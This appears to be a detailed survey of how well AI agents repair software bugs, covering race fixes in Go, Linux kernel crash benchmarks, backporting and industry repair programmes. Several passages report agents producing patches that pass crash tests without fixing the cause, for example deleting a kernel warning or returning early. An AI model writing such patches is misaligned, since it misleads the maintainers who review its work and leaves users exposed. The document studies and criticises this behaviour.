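Suppose a race makes a program fail in 5% of runs, and an agent's patch does nothing about it. The chance that ten runs in a row all pass is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so ten clean runs would approve this useless patch about 60% of the time. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Le and colleagues replay each PoC ten times, partly to catch races. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 runs to check patches for the Linux kernel, and *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 runs to check repairs of data races at Uber. The table gives the chance that a patch that has no effect on the bug passes each test.

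| Runs | Race fails in 5% of runs | In 1% | In 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 0.004% | 37% |

A patch that only reduced the race from 5% of runs to 0.1% would still pass all 1,000 runs more than a third of the time. These figures assume that the runs are independent. A thousand runs on the same idle machine may schedule the threads in much the same way each time, which would make them weaker evidence that the race is fixed.

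A race detector such as ThreadSanitizer improves the odds of catching a race because it reports two unordered memory accesses even when the program produces the right result. But it only checks the code that the tests execute.

Unreliable crashes also make benchmarks harder to build. For *Code Researcher*, Singh, Joel and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 279 old kernel crashes. In 27 cases the faulty kernel didn't crash, and in 43 it still crashed with the official fix in place. They dropped these, along with nine kernels they couldn't run. Huang and colleagues try to reproduce each crash up to five times before giving up. A crash that occurs in 5% of runs has only a 23% chance of appearing in five attempts, so their benchmark probably contains few of the bugs that are hardest to test.

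### Dr.Fix and the data races at Uber

The most detailed evidence on race repair comes from Uber, which maintains about 100 million lines of Go code. Its tests find 5–15 new data races a day, and developers took 11 days on average to close a report. Behrang and colleagues built Dr.Fix to fix these races.

Dr.Fix starts from the race detector's report, which contains the call stacks of both threads. The faulty code is not always where the threads conflict, so Dr.Fix tries three places: the functions that touch the shared data, the test that was running, and the last function that both threads have in common. It reduces the code there to a skeleton that keeps only the shared variables and the operations that start or coordinate threads. It then finds the most similar skeleton among 272 races that Uber's experts had fixed, and gives that example to a language model. If the model's patch compiles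 and passes the 1,000 test runs, Dr.Fix sends it to the code's owner for review.

Over 18 months, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model, the results were:

| Stage | Races | Share of all 404 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible races | 404 | 100% |
| Dr.Fix produced a patch that passed its tests | 224 | 55% |
| Developers accepted the patch | 193 | 48% |

Developers accepted 86% of the patches they received, eight of them after small style changes. They rejected the other 31 because the patches were hard to read, were wrong despite passing the tests, or were less appealing to them than a larger rewrite. Behrang and colleagues don't say how many of the 31 were wrong. They also don't report how many accepted patches developers later had to revert, so the 86% measures what reviewers thought at the time.

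One of the accepted patches shows why adding a lock can be the wrong repair. The program started a group of tasks that all added entries to a shared table, and then waited for them to finish before reading it. In simplified form:

```go
for i := 1; i < 100; i++ {
    go func() {
        wg.Add(1)        // counts this task, but only once it runs
        defer wg.Done()
        addEntry(table)  // takes a lock
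    }()
}
wg.Wait()                // may return too early
readAll(table)           // takes no lock
```

`Wait` returns when the count of unfinished tasks is zero. A task that hasn't started isn't in the count, so the program can start reading while some tasks are still writing. A lock around the final read would stop that read from racing with the writes, but the program would still sometimes read a table with missing entries. Dr.Fix moved `wg.Add(1)` to just before the task starts, which fixes both problems without a new lock.

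Another race occurred only when a deadline expired before a task had finished. The waiting function then read an error value that the task might still be writing. A test that never reaches the deadline can't reveal this race, no matter how many times it runs.

Behrang and colleagues tested which parts of Dr.Fix mattered by running it with GPT-4o on 403 races that developers had already fixed. Without any example, it produced a test-passing patch for 47% of the races. Examples chosen by ordinary text similarity raised this to 50%, and examples chosen by skeleton raised it to 66%. A newer model, o1-preview, reached about 73%. Nobody reviewed most of these patches, so the figures are comparable with the 55% above but not with the 48%.

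For 21% of the races that GPT-4o couldn't repair, Uber's developers had changed more than two files, which was Dr.Fix's limit. For another 19%, they had changed or reduced the parallelism, which Dr.Fix deliberately avoids. An agent at Google was criticized for making parallel code run sequentially, but Uber's developers evidently think this is sometimes the right fix.

Race reports closed in three days when Dr.Fix handled them, compared with 11 days otherwise. Some of the difference may be because Dr.Fix solves the easier races. These figures also measure how long a report stayed open, not how long anyone worked on it. Of the 21 developers who answered a survey, 14 estimated that a patch had saved them at most a day.

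Several features of Go make these results a poor guide to C and C++. In Go, a task that a function starts can use the function's variables directly, so it's easy to share one by accident. Accidental sharing accounts for 91 of the 193 accepted repairs, and the fix is often to give each task its own copy of the variable. Another 26 involved tests that ran in parallel and shared data. Only 50 involved missing or wrong synchronisation, the category closest to the usual concurrency bugs in a kernel. Go also frees unused memory automatically, so a race rarely causes a use-after-free.

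### Crash repair in the Linux kernel

Research on kernel repair mostly draws on syzbot, a Google service that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports crashes to its developers. According to *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), syzbot listed more than 6,500 fixed Linux bugs and over 1,500 open ones. A typical entry has a crash report and a small program that triggers the crash, but no human explanation of what went wrong. Testing each patch is slow because it requires building a kernel and starting it in a virtual machine.

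The first benchmark of this kind, *KGym* (2024), contains 279 crashes. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* gives its scores, which are now outdated, as 0.72% (two bugs) when the model had no help and 5.38% (15 bugs) when it did.

Singh and colleagues got much better results in 2025 by having an agent read more before writing a patch. Their agent, Code Researcher, follows calls and data through the kernel, looks for code that departs from the usual pattern, and searches the history of past changes. It opened about ten files per attempt, compared with 1.33 for SWE-agent, a general coding agent. With GPT-4o and five attempts per bug, Code Researcher stopped 48% of the 200 reproducible crashes, and SWE-agent stopped 31.5%. Code Researcher stopped 58% when the stronger model o1 wrote the patches.

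Singh and colleagues also switched off the agent's search through past changes, and the score fell from 48% to 38%. But they reran only the 96 bugs that the full version had already solved. The agent's results vary from run to run, so a second run of the full version would have failed on some of those bugs too. The search therefore probably adds less than ten percentage points.

*kAgent* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent (earlier called CrashFixer) that writes down a theory of what caused a crash before it edits any code. It picks the patch that best fits the theory, and revises both if the kernel still crashes. It also gets a shortened record of the functions that ran before the crash. Reusing compiled files cut the time to build a kernel from 19 minutes to under three, which made it practical to test up to 16 rounds of patches per bug.

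With Gemini 2.5 Pro, kAgent stopped about 65% of KGym's crashes when it was told which files the developers had changed. Mathai and colleagues report 54.5% without that help, but this figure is doubtful because they give 142 as both the number of single-file bugs for which the agent named the right file and the number it patched. Finding the right file doesn't guarantee a repair.

They also read the patches from one run, which had stopped 79 crashes, and compared each with the official fix:

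| Verdict | Patches, of 79 |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 26 (33%) |
| Aimed at the right cause, but not equivalent | 12 (15%) |
| Stopped the crash by changing or removing functionality | 41 (52%) |

One of the 41 dealt with a crash that began with a warning the kernel developers had put in the code to report an unexpected case. The agent deleted the warning, while the developers added code to handle the case.

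### The 2026 results

Huang and colleagues use newer bugs. Their benchmark, Live-kBench, collects crashes from syzbot every week, and its first edition has 534 crashes reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Agents received the crash report and could test their patches as they worked, but they had to find the right files themselves.

| Model | Crashes stopped | Stopped, with a patch matching the developers' fix |
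|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6% | 8.2% |

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified patches as matching or not by majority vote. Its classifications agreed with human judgments on about 90% of the patches that Mathai and colleagues had read. To match, a patch had to have the same structure and logic, with only variable names allowed to differ. A correct patch can easily fail this test, so the share of bugs that Claude Opus 4.5 actually repaired lies between 20% and 74%.

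The review by Mathai and colleagues suggests that the real repair rate is in the lower half of that range. If about 52% of the crash-stopping patches on Live-kBench were also wrong, the rate would be at most 36%. This is a rough guess, because it applies the error rate of one agent and model to another. All these models are much weaker than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

Letting the agent test its patches mainly helped it stop crashes. With no spending limit, Gemini 3 Pro stopped 58.1% of crashes without testing and 75.0% with it, but its share of patches matching the official ones rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. Some of the additional patches may be valid but different repairs, though Huang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to patches that stop the crash without fixing its cause. Testing was also slow. In an average attempt, test runs took 33 minutes and the model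 took less than five.

Among the patches that stopped a crash without matching the official fix, Huang and colleagues describe three common faults:

- The patch returns early, before the program reaches the failing check.
- It replaces a bad value with a valid one, so the program carries on and never reports the error.
- It prevents the crash but leaves other data or the error handling inconsistent.

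Ten attempts per bug raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores to about 90% of crashes stopped and 30% matched. A project would still have to choose which of the ten patches to keep. For many of the 52 bugs still unresolved after ten attempts, the patch had repaired only part of a component, or had fixed the original bug but the test program then hit another one.

The paper's abstract also says that agents produced up to 25% more matching patches for bugs fixed before the model's training ended, which would suggest memorisation. That 25% is a relative difference. With ten attempts, the rates were 33.0% for the older bugs and 26.3% for the newer ones, and with one attempt they were 15.6% and 13.0%. The percentages imply 218 older bugs and 316 newer ones, and with groups of that size both gaps could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of two points in the same direction. Together, these results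 are only weak evidence of memorisation.

### How little is known about C and C++

There is little evidence on how well agents repair concurrency bugs in C and C++. Kernel crash benchmarks include races, but their main scores combine all kinds of crash, so a good overall score could hide poor results on races and deadlocks. Sorting the crashes by reported error type wouldn't fully separate out the concurrency bugs, because a race can be reported as a use-after-free.

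Singh and colleagues describe one race in detail, in the kernel's QRTR networking code. Several functions searched a shared tree without RCU, a kernel mechanism that keeps data valid for readers while other threads change it. Code Researcher identified the problem and added RCU protection to one function. This stopped the crash, but other functions still searched the tree without protection. A developer who knew what to look for could have finished the repair quickly, but anyone relying on the crash test would have accepted the partial fix as complete.

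Dr.Fix doesn't address deadlocks, which Behrang and colleagues leave for future work. For the kernel, a useful first step would be to report scores separately for the Live-kBench bugs whose official fix adds, moves or removes a lock.

### Carrying existing fixes back to older kernels

Many computers run older versions of Linux that still receive security fixes. Developers usually repair a bug in the newest version first and then adapt the patch to the older ones, a process called backporting. Backporting is easier than writing a new fix because somebody has already found the cause, decided how to remove it and had the fix reviewed. For a race, the original patch also shows which lock to use and where. The developer still has to find the matching place in the older code and make the patch fit.

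Adapting a fix to an older kernel can still be difficult. *PortGPT* (2025) describes a use-after-free whose fix moved a check into an earlier function. One of the two functions the patch changed did not exist in Linux 5.4. Its code was then part of a different function in another file, and one of the variables had a different name. A developer had to search the project's history to find this out. The PortGPT system gives GPT-4o tools for the same kind of search. It adapts each piece of the patch separately, then compiles the result and uses any error messages to correct it.

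PortGPT succeeded on 89% of 1,815 cases from earlier studies and on 62% of 146 harder ones. It also adapted nine of 18 recent patches for the Linux 6.1 stable branch, and the kernel's maintainers merged all nine.

That perfect merge rate covers only half of the patches attempted, and the researchers had checked those nine thoroughly before sending them. Nine is also a small sample. If maintainers normally rejected one such patch in ten, they would still accept all nine about 39% of the time.

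High average success rates in backporting can come from easy cases. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five tools, including PortGPT, on a new collection of 1,234 cases from Linux and other projects. The best success rate was 85.2% when the old version needed exactly the same change in the same place, but 24.0% when the patch needed structural changes. Git's ordinary command for copying a change can usually handle the first kind of case without AI.

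In one of these harder cases, a Linux patch added a field to a data structure that didn't exist in the kernel of GrapheneOS, a version of Android. The backport had to pass the value through a chain of four functions instead, and even the best tool failed. The low rate may slightly understate performance, since comparing a patch with the official backport can penalise a correct patch that is written differently. PortGPT passed 80% of the 45 cases for which Yang and colleagues had working tests and PoCs.

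## Company reports of repair at scale

Google, OpenAI and Mozilla have used AI on more real, unfixed bugs than most research teams could handle. Their reports also cover work that benchmarks leave out, such as choosing who reviews a patch and getting the fix to users. But the companies choose what to publish, and they usually give the number of fixes without the number of patches their agents wrote, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

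| Programme | Published result | Number needed for a success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's CodeMender | 72 fixes merged upstream by October 2025 | Patches submitted |
| Chrome's pipeline | Hundreds of security bugs | Patches that models wrote, and how many of them people rejected |
| Firefox | 423 security bugs fixed in April 2026 | Patches that models wrote |
| Patch the Planet | 37 patches merged by June 2026 | Patches submitted |
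| OpenAI's Linux kernel run | Candidate patches for 948 vulnerabilities | Patches accepted |
| OpenAI's Defense Factory | 0.53% of fixes rolled back | Total fixes, and patches that reviewers rejected |

### CodeMender and OSS-Fuzz

By October 2025, open-source projects had merged 72 security fixes from CodeMender, Google DeepMind's repair agent. This shows that maintainers accept an agent's patches at least some of the time, but the acceptance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many patches were submitted.

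In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when the service finds a memory-safety bug in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash details and the source code to CodeMender. The agent explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. During the beta phase, Google engineers also read the proposed patches. Projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive patches automatically unless they opt out, but Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. The announcement appeared when the service opened, so it doesn't report how many patches were merged.

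OSS-Fuzz gives an agent favourable conditions, because every bug comes with a triggering input and a working build, which allow patches to be checked automatically. But many wrong patches pass such checks, as the PatchBench results showed. CodeMender may do better than the agents tested there, but the engineers probably still have many wrong patches to catch.

Kilian and Ingram describe this human review as temporary. If Google ends it before the automatic checks improve, maintainers will have to catch those patches themselves. Google could show whether stopping is safe by publishing the share of patches its engineers reject.

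### Chrome's pipeline

Google also uses AI to repair its Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) divides the life of a security bug into five steps: finding it, triaging it, fixing it, releasing an update, and restarting the user's browser to apply the update. Google uses its Gemini models to automate parts of the first three. One early find was a bug more than 13 years old that let a compromised web-page process read local files. The Chrome team then gave its bug-finding agents a knowledge base that includes the browser's past CVEs and version history.

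Google says the work covers hundreds of security bugs. Even a precise count of merged Chrome patches wouldn't be comparable with CodeMender's 72, because the Chrome team decides what enters its own code, while CodeMender's patches needed approval from maintainers outside Google. The five steps also show how much remains after a merge, since even a faster patch doesn't protect users until Google ships it and they restart the browser.

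### Firefox: AI finds the bugs, people fix them

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of a large repair effort, but it says people made the repairs. Firefox's developers fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, all fixed in Firefox 150, and roughly a third of another 111, for a total of about 308, or 73%.

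Mozilla built its harness on top of its existing fuzzing tools. Each agent searched a particular file for a bug and had to produce a test case that triggered it. People did the rest. More than 100 contributed code, and others triaged the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. That is an average of at most about four April fixes per contributor, but Mozilla still describes months of long days and writes that every bug "requires care and attention to properly fix."

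Many of the fixes were probably for memory-safety bugs. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. It gives that rating to problems such as use-after-frees and out-of-bounds accesses when a sanitizer reports them, without first checking whether they are exploitable. Two of the 12 bug reports it made public describe races that led to a use-after-free.

The account doesn't separate patches that a model drafted from patches that people wrote from scratch. It is therefore good evidence that AI can find these bugs in mature code and that a large team can keep up with them, but it gives little evidence about whether agents can fix them. Few projects have such a team, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) notes that Mozilla has far more resources than many open-source projects. Even so, when Anthropic sent its first batch of more than 100 bugs early in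 the year, Mozilla called in several engineering teams and handled it much like a security incident.

Totals like Mozilla's also depend on what the company counts. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find under shared CVE numbers. Three of these numbers cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, so a tally of CVEs would count those 316 bugs as three.

A single design change can also replace many patches. Outside researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering basic JavaScript objects that other code relies on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of patching each escape route separately. It later found in its logs that AI agents had tried the same approach many times and failed. In a count of patches, a repair like this counts no more than any other, and an agent that receives one crash at a time is unlikely to propose it.

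### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's initiative with Trail of Bits, gives projects engineers as well as models. In the first round, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers worked full-time on 19 projects with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. After agreeing on the work with the maintainers, they reproduced each finding, checked it against the project's documentation, removed duplicates, reassessed its severity, and wrote or refined a patch. The maintainers decided what to merge.

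By 22 June 2026, the engineers had identified hundreds of security issues, and projects had merged dozens of patches. Trail of Bits counted 37 merged patches for June, or about two per project. Many other issues were still in private disclosure, so the difference between "hundreds" and 37 doesn't measure how often repairs failed.

OpenAI considers the manual review essential, because its models still produce many false positives. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects before maintainers saw any of them. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one report remained for every 20 raw findings, although some of the reduction presumably came from merging duplicates.

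The 37 patches therefore show what skilled engineers can do with an agent's help. An agent alone would probably do worse. The engineers might also have fixed many of the same bugs without an agent, though more slowly, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison to test this.

The first round also provides limited evidence about memory safety. Of the nine participants that OpenAI names, only curl, freenginx and Python have large amounts of C code. Most of the others use Go or Python, languages that prevent most memory-safety errors. OpenAI reports that more than 30 projects have committed to take part, so later rounds could include more C and C++.

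### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased cybersecurity model on the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the system generated patches for 948 vulnerabilities, at an API cost of $1.2 million. All 948 are local privilege escalations, which let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. This category describes what an attacker gains rather than the programming error, so the total doesn't show how many are memory-safety or concurrency bugs, though most probably are because the kernel is written mainly in C.

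Some agents chose parts of the kernel to examine, and others looked there for suspicious code. Further agents reproduced the suspected bugs in virtual machines, tested whether they gave full control, and drafted patches. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the count at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities examined | 2,308 |
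| Vulnerabilities reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities with a candidate patch | 948 |
| Already fixed in the kernel | 61 |
| Patch in preparation | 43 |
| Under public discussion | 299 |

The 948 bugs include only those that gave full control, and OpenAI counted variants of one bug once after comparing the 1,169 exploits and the fixes they needed. The 1,724 reproduced bugs may still contain duplicates. The ratio of the two counts, 55%, is therefore not the share of reproduced bugs that the agents could patch.

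Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, writes that the system "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, but also describes the patches as candidates for human review. OpenAI's researchers review the results before sending them to the kernel's maintainers. By early November, the researchers had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious, and were working through the rest with partners from Patch the Planet.

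The last three rows of the table show the results after ten days of running the system and analysing its output. If the vulnerabilities in those rows all belong to the 948, which seems likely, the kernel had fixes for 61 (6%) of them, and 545 (57%) had not reached any of the three stages. Linux developers had done some of this work independently, so at most 61 of OpenAI's patches had been merged by then. But ten days is a short time for kernel review, and the low share reflects the wait for review more than the quality of the patches.

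Neither OpenAI's summary nor the press coverage gives the share of the 948 patches that are correct. A patch can block an exploit and still be wrong. Mathai and colleagues read kernel patches that stopped crashes and found about half of them wrong, though OpenAI's model is far stronger than the one they tested and should do better. Independent kernel developers could estimate the share of correct patches by reading a random sample of 100.

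Even a wrong candidate fix can help maintainers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* encourages people who report a bug to propose a tested fix, because this saves maintainers a lot of time and helps them understand the bug, even if they choose a different fix. But this advice assumes that the reporter has studied the code for a long time and so usually knows how to fix it. An agent may present a patch just as confidently without that understanding, and a maintainer who follows it to the wrong cause will lose time.

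### What an accepted fix costs

The API cost per candidate patch is

$1.21 million / 948 ≈ $1,276

and OpenAI's own figure, presumably calculated from the unrounded total, is $1,279. This covers every stage from the first search to the patch, including work on suspected bugs that came to nothing. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI*, calls it the cost per vulnerability, which is the better label. Writing the patch was probably a small part of it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Codex spent $0.86 per bug on repair alone. It used an older model on smaller programs, and kernel patches cost more to test, but probably not a thousand times more.

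For an accepted fix, somebody also has to review the patch, and the accepted patches have to carry the cost of the rejected ones:

cost per accepted fix = (cost per candidate + cost of reviewing it) / share accepted

If OpenAI's researchers and the maintainers spend a total of four hours on a review, and their time costs $100 an hour, each candidate costs $1,679.

| Share of candidates accepted | Cost per accepted fix |
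|---|---|
| 100% | $1,679 |
| 50% | $3,358 |
| 25% | $6,716 |

Under the same assumption, reviewing all 948 patches would take 3,792 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Finding a qualified reviewer may well be harder than finding the money, since few people know any given part of the kernel well.

The cost per accepted fix isn't known yet. Dividing the $1.2 million API cost by the 61 vulnerabilities fixed so far gives almost $20,000 each, but that figure will fall as maintainers merge more patches. OpenAI also sets its own API prices, so the run may have cost the company a different amount.

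Finding bugs is quickly getting cheaper. According to Radar Digital, a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $513,690 and yielded 166 vulnerabilities of the same kind, or about $3,095 each. The cost per vulnerability fell by 59% between July and October. Human review is unlikely to get cheaper that fast. If review cost $400 per patch, it would have made up 11% of the cost of a reviewed candidate in July and 24% in October.

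### The Defense Factory and its rollback rate

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how the company finds and repairs vulnerabilities in its own systems with a set of agents it calls the Defense Factory. The system grew out of an emergency sprint in which more than 250 people worked across more than 100 service areas. Agents collected findings and identified 37% of them as duplicates. They also tried to reproduce vulnerabilities in isolated copies of the services, and succeeded for 19.5% of the findings. Other agents worked out which team owned the affected code.

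Codex wrote all the patches. Agents tested them against running services to check that the vulnerabilities were gone and that normal behaviour was intact. People reviewed the consequential changes, and OpenAI began retesting fixes after deployment.

OpenAI reports that it rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, but not how many fixes there were. The figure could mean one rollback in 189 fixes, which would be consistent with a true rate as high as almost 3%, or ten in 1,887, which would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

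Engineers usually roll back a change because it broke something, so a rollback rate this low is reasonable evidence that the patches seldom caused failures that engineers noticed and fixed by rolling back. Benchmarks can't measure this because nobody depends on a benchmark program for daily work.

But engineers roll back only some kinds of faulty patch. Here is an invented example with 1,000 fixes, in which 7% are incomplete, the rate that Li and Paxson estimated for human security fixes:

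| What the fix does | Fixes | Rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the vulnerability and breaks nothing | 880 | 0 |
| Leaves part of the vulnerability open | 70 | 0 |
| Changes behaviour that nobody is checking | 40 | 0 |
| Breaks a service, and engineers add a second patch | 5 | 0 |
| Breaks a service, and engineers undo the fix | 5 | 5 |

The rollback rate is 0.5%, although 12% of the fixes are faulty. An incomplete security fix rarely causes an outage, so it can go unnoticed until someone finds the remaining hole. That typically took about half a year in Li and Paxson's data, so a rollback rate measured soon after a sprint would miss most incomplete fixes. Even after finding the hole, developers would naturally add another patch, since undoing the first would reopen the part it closed.

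Some patches in OpenAI's count may also have caused no problems only because they weren't running. The follow-up checks showed that merged patches had not always reached every running copy of a service. The rate also measures the whole process rather than Codex alone, because reviewers presumably rejected some bad patches before release.

The FLAWED study by Mierczuk and colleagues was much more negative, concluding that highly automated repair pipelines are more likely to change behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide them than to fix them. The 0.53% rollback rate doesn't refute this, since few of those faults would lead to a rollback. OpenAI's sprint probably also included many bugs simpler than those in FLAWED.

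Faulty patches can go unnoticed even in closely watched code. In research at Northwestern University, Wu built Klaus, a system that analyses how a patch changes a program's behaviour. It found previously unnoticed regressions in real Linux kernel patches. Running a similar tool on a sample of OpenAI's merged fixes would give a better idea of their quality than the rollback rate.

OpenAI retests deployed fixes to check whether they close the vulnerability. The share that pass would be more informative than the share rolled back. OpenAI's playbook for other companies recommends a similar measure of whether deployed fixes close exposures faster without breaking services.

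The Defense Factory is also only indirect evidence about memory safety. OpenAI doesn't break its fixes down by type of bug, and online services tend to have other weaknesses, such as missing permission checks. An engineer can also undo a change to a service within minutes, but a faulty Linux kernel patch may spread to many distributions and devices before anyone reports a problem.

### How much outsiders have measured

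Company reports provide much of what is known about repair at scale. Lbath and colleagues, who drew on more than 50,000 sources, judged repair, including patch checking, to be the least measured part of AI vulnerability research. Much of the evidence comes from the organisations that build the systems, and the researchers mark the ratings in their capability map that depend on a developer's own report. Where nobody has published a correctness rate, they assign the category themselves.

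The largest repair count comes from Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for scanning and repairing customers' code. SecurityWeek reports that the tool has processed more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 repositories since March 2026. It also reports that human reviewers have confirmed more than 70,000 fixes and that another 500,000 findings were "resolved automatically". Even if OpenAI's figures are accurate, they are hard to interpret. The confirmed fixes average only about two per repository, and they could be most of the patches the tool proposed or a small fraction of them. "Resolved" could mean that the tool fixed a bug, dismissed a false alarm or detected that somebody had already changed the code.

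Public records provide a check that doesn't depend on the companies. Lbath and colleagues examined the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, in which the finder gives the maintainer time to fix a bug before publishing it. They found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix. If agents had taken over most of the repair work, that time would probably have fallen. But the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and AI may have helped maintainers handle the extra work without slowing down. The records can't separate these effects because they don't show whether a person or an AI wrote each fix.

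## What maintainers did with AI reports and patches, and what it cost them

Maintainers have fixed most of the bugs reported by selective programmes, but only a minority of those reported in bulk. Maintainers who wrote about their workload in 2026 complained more about the number of valid reports than about false ones.

### How many reports led to a fix

Lbath and colleagues compiled reports and fixes for eight programmes, one of which appears twice:

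| How reports reach the owner | Programme | AI finds the bugs | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As part of the owner's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | No | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Selected reports | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | No | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Selected reports | Big Sleep | Yes | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Selected reports | FuzzingBrain | Yes | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | No | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
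| In bulk | Anthropic, after a check by an outside firm | Yes | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet | Yes | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| In bulk | XBOW | Yes | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | Yes | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities. FuzzingBrain and XBOW are AI systems, and XBOW sent its reports through HackerOne, a platform that passes vulnerability reports to the software's owners.

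The syzbot row shows that Linux developers fixed about a quarter of syzbot's crash reports within 90 days between 2019 and 2023. Maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports open before language models wrote any of them. The share fixed is about the same for Patch the Planet and for Anthropic's checked reports.

A report can be correct and still go unfixed. By June 2025, the organisations that received XBOW's reports had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those, about 640, genuine, but had fixed only 130 bugs. Some of the others may have been duplicates or too minor to fix. Few of Anthropic's 1,871 reviewed reports can be false, because an outside firm had checked each one, yet three-quarters were still open in November 2026.

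Many of the unfixed reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have fixed them yet. Suppose a programme sends 100 reports a month for six months, and each one takes four months to fix. At the end of the sixth month, maintainers will have fixed only the reports from the first two months. The programme's fix rate is then 33%, even though every report will eventually be fixed.

Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity and severity of their findings. Some rates cover only fixes made within 90 days, and others include every fix up to the date of the count. The human check may not be the only reason that reports in one of Anthropic's two rows were five times as likely to lead to a fix. Anthropic gave the firms its most severe findings first, and maintainers would probably have fixed those sooner anyway.

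Patches have a better record than reports. Lbath and colleagues cite a merge rate of 69% for the patches from Patch the Planet. This fits the programme's 24% fix rate if most of its reports came without a patch. If all 506 fixes were merged patches from the programme, it would have submitted about 730 patches, or roughly one for every three reports. The other 31% may include patches that maintainers rejected, replaced with their own or hadn't yet read. The 69% also reflects the work of Trail of Bits engineers as well as an agent.

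Automatic security updates to the libraries a project depends on, an older kind of automated patch, did about as well. In a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of these updates, and 3% of the updates broke the build. Such an update usually changes little more than a version number, so it is much easier to review than a new memory-safety fix.

### How long a fix takes

The longest record comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports vulnerabilities to software vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that fixes take about as long as before. Among the cases that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks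 and 28 fixed cases.

None of these advisories credits an AI system, so they can show whether the large number of AI reports slowed vendors' work on other bugs, but not how quickly vendors fix the bugs that AI finds.

A median that covers only fixed reports also doesn't show whether the backlog is growing. If a vendor fixes 90 of 100 reports one year and 150 of 400 the next, the median can stay at 110 days while the number of unfixed reports rises from 10 to 250. The 120-day deadline probably keeps the median steady too, since vendors tend to plan their releases around it.

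Chrome's public bug tracker includes AI reports. The Chrome team took a median of 50 days to fix bugs reported from outside between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. The team may fix these bugs faster because the reports come with a working test case, or because the bugs are simpler or more urgent.

All these figures are in calendar days. They include the time a report spends waiting, so they don't measure how many hours a reviewer needs for an AI-written patch.

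### curl: fewer false reports, more work

Daniel Stenberg has described the effect of AI reports on curl almost week by week. In 2025 his team confirmed only about 5% of the reports it received as vulnerabilities, but some AI reports were already good. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, the project received six reports in one week that December, two of them obvious AI junk and one describing a real problem. He spent "many hours" that week looking into possible security issues. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then waiting for the next release.

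The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Junk reports had almost disappeared by then. Removing rewards may have helped, but better models probably did too, because developers of many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same flood of good reports.

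Better reports gave curl's maintainers more work. In April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg later said that, for most of 2026, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs. At these rates, a period that brought 100 reports in 2025, about five of them vulnerabilities, would have brought 200 in 2026. About 31 of those would be vulnerabilities and 86 ordinary bugs, for a total of 117 problems to fix and about six times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025.

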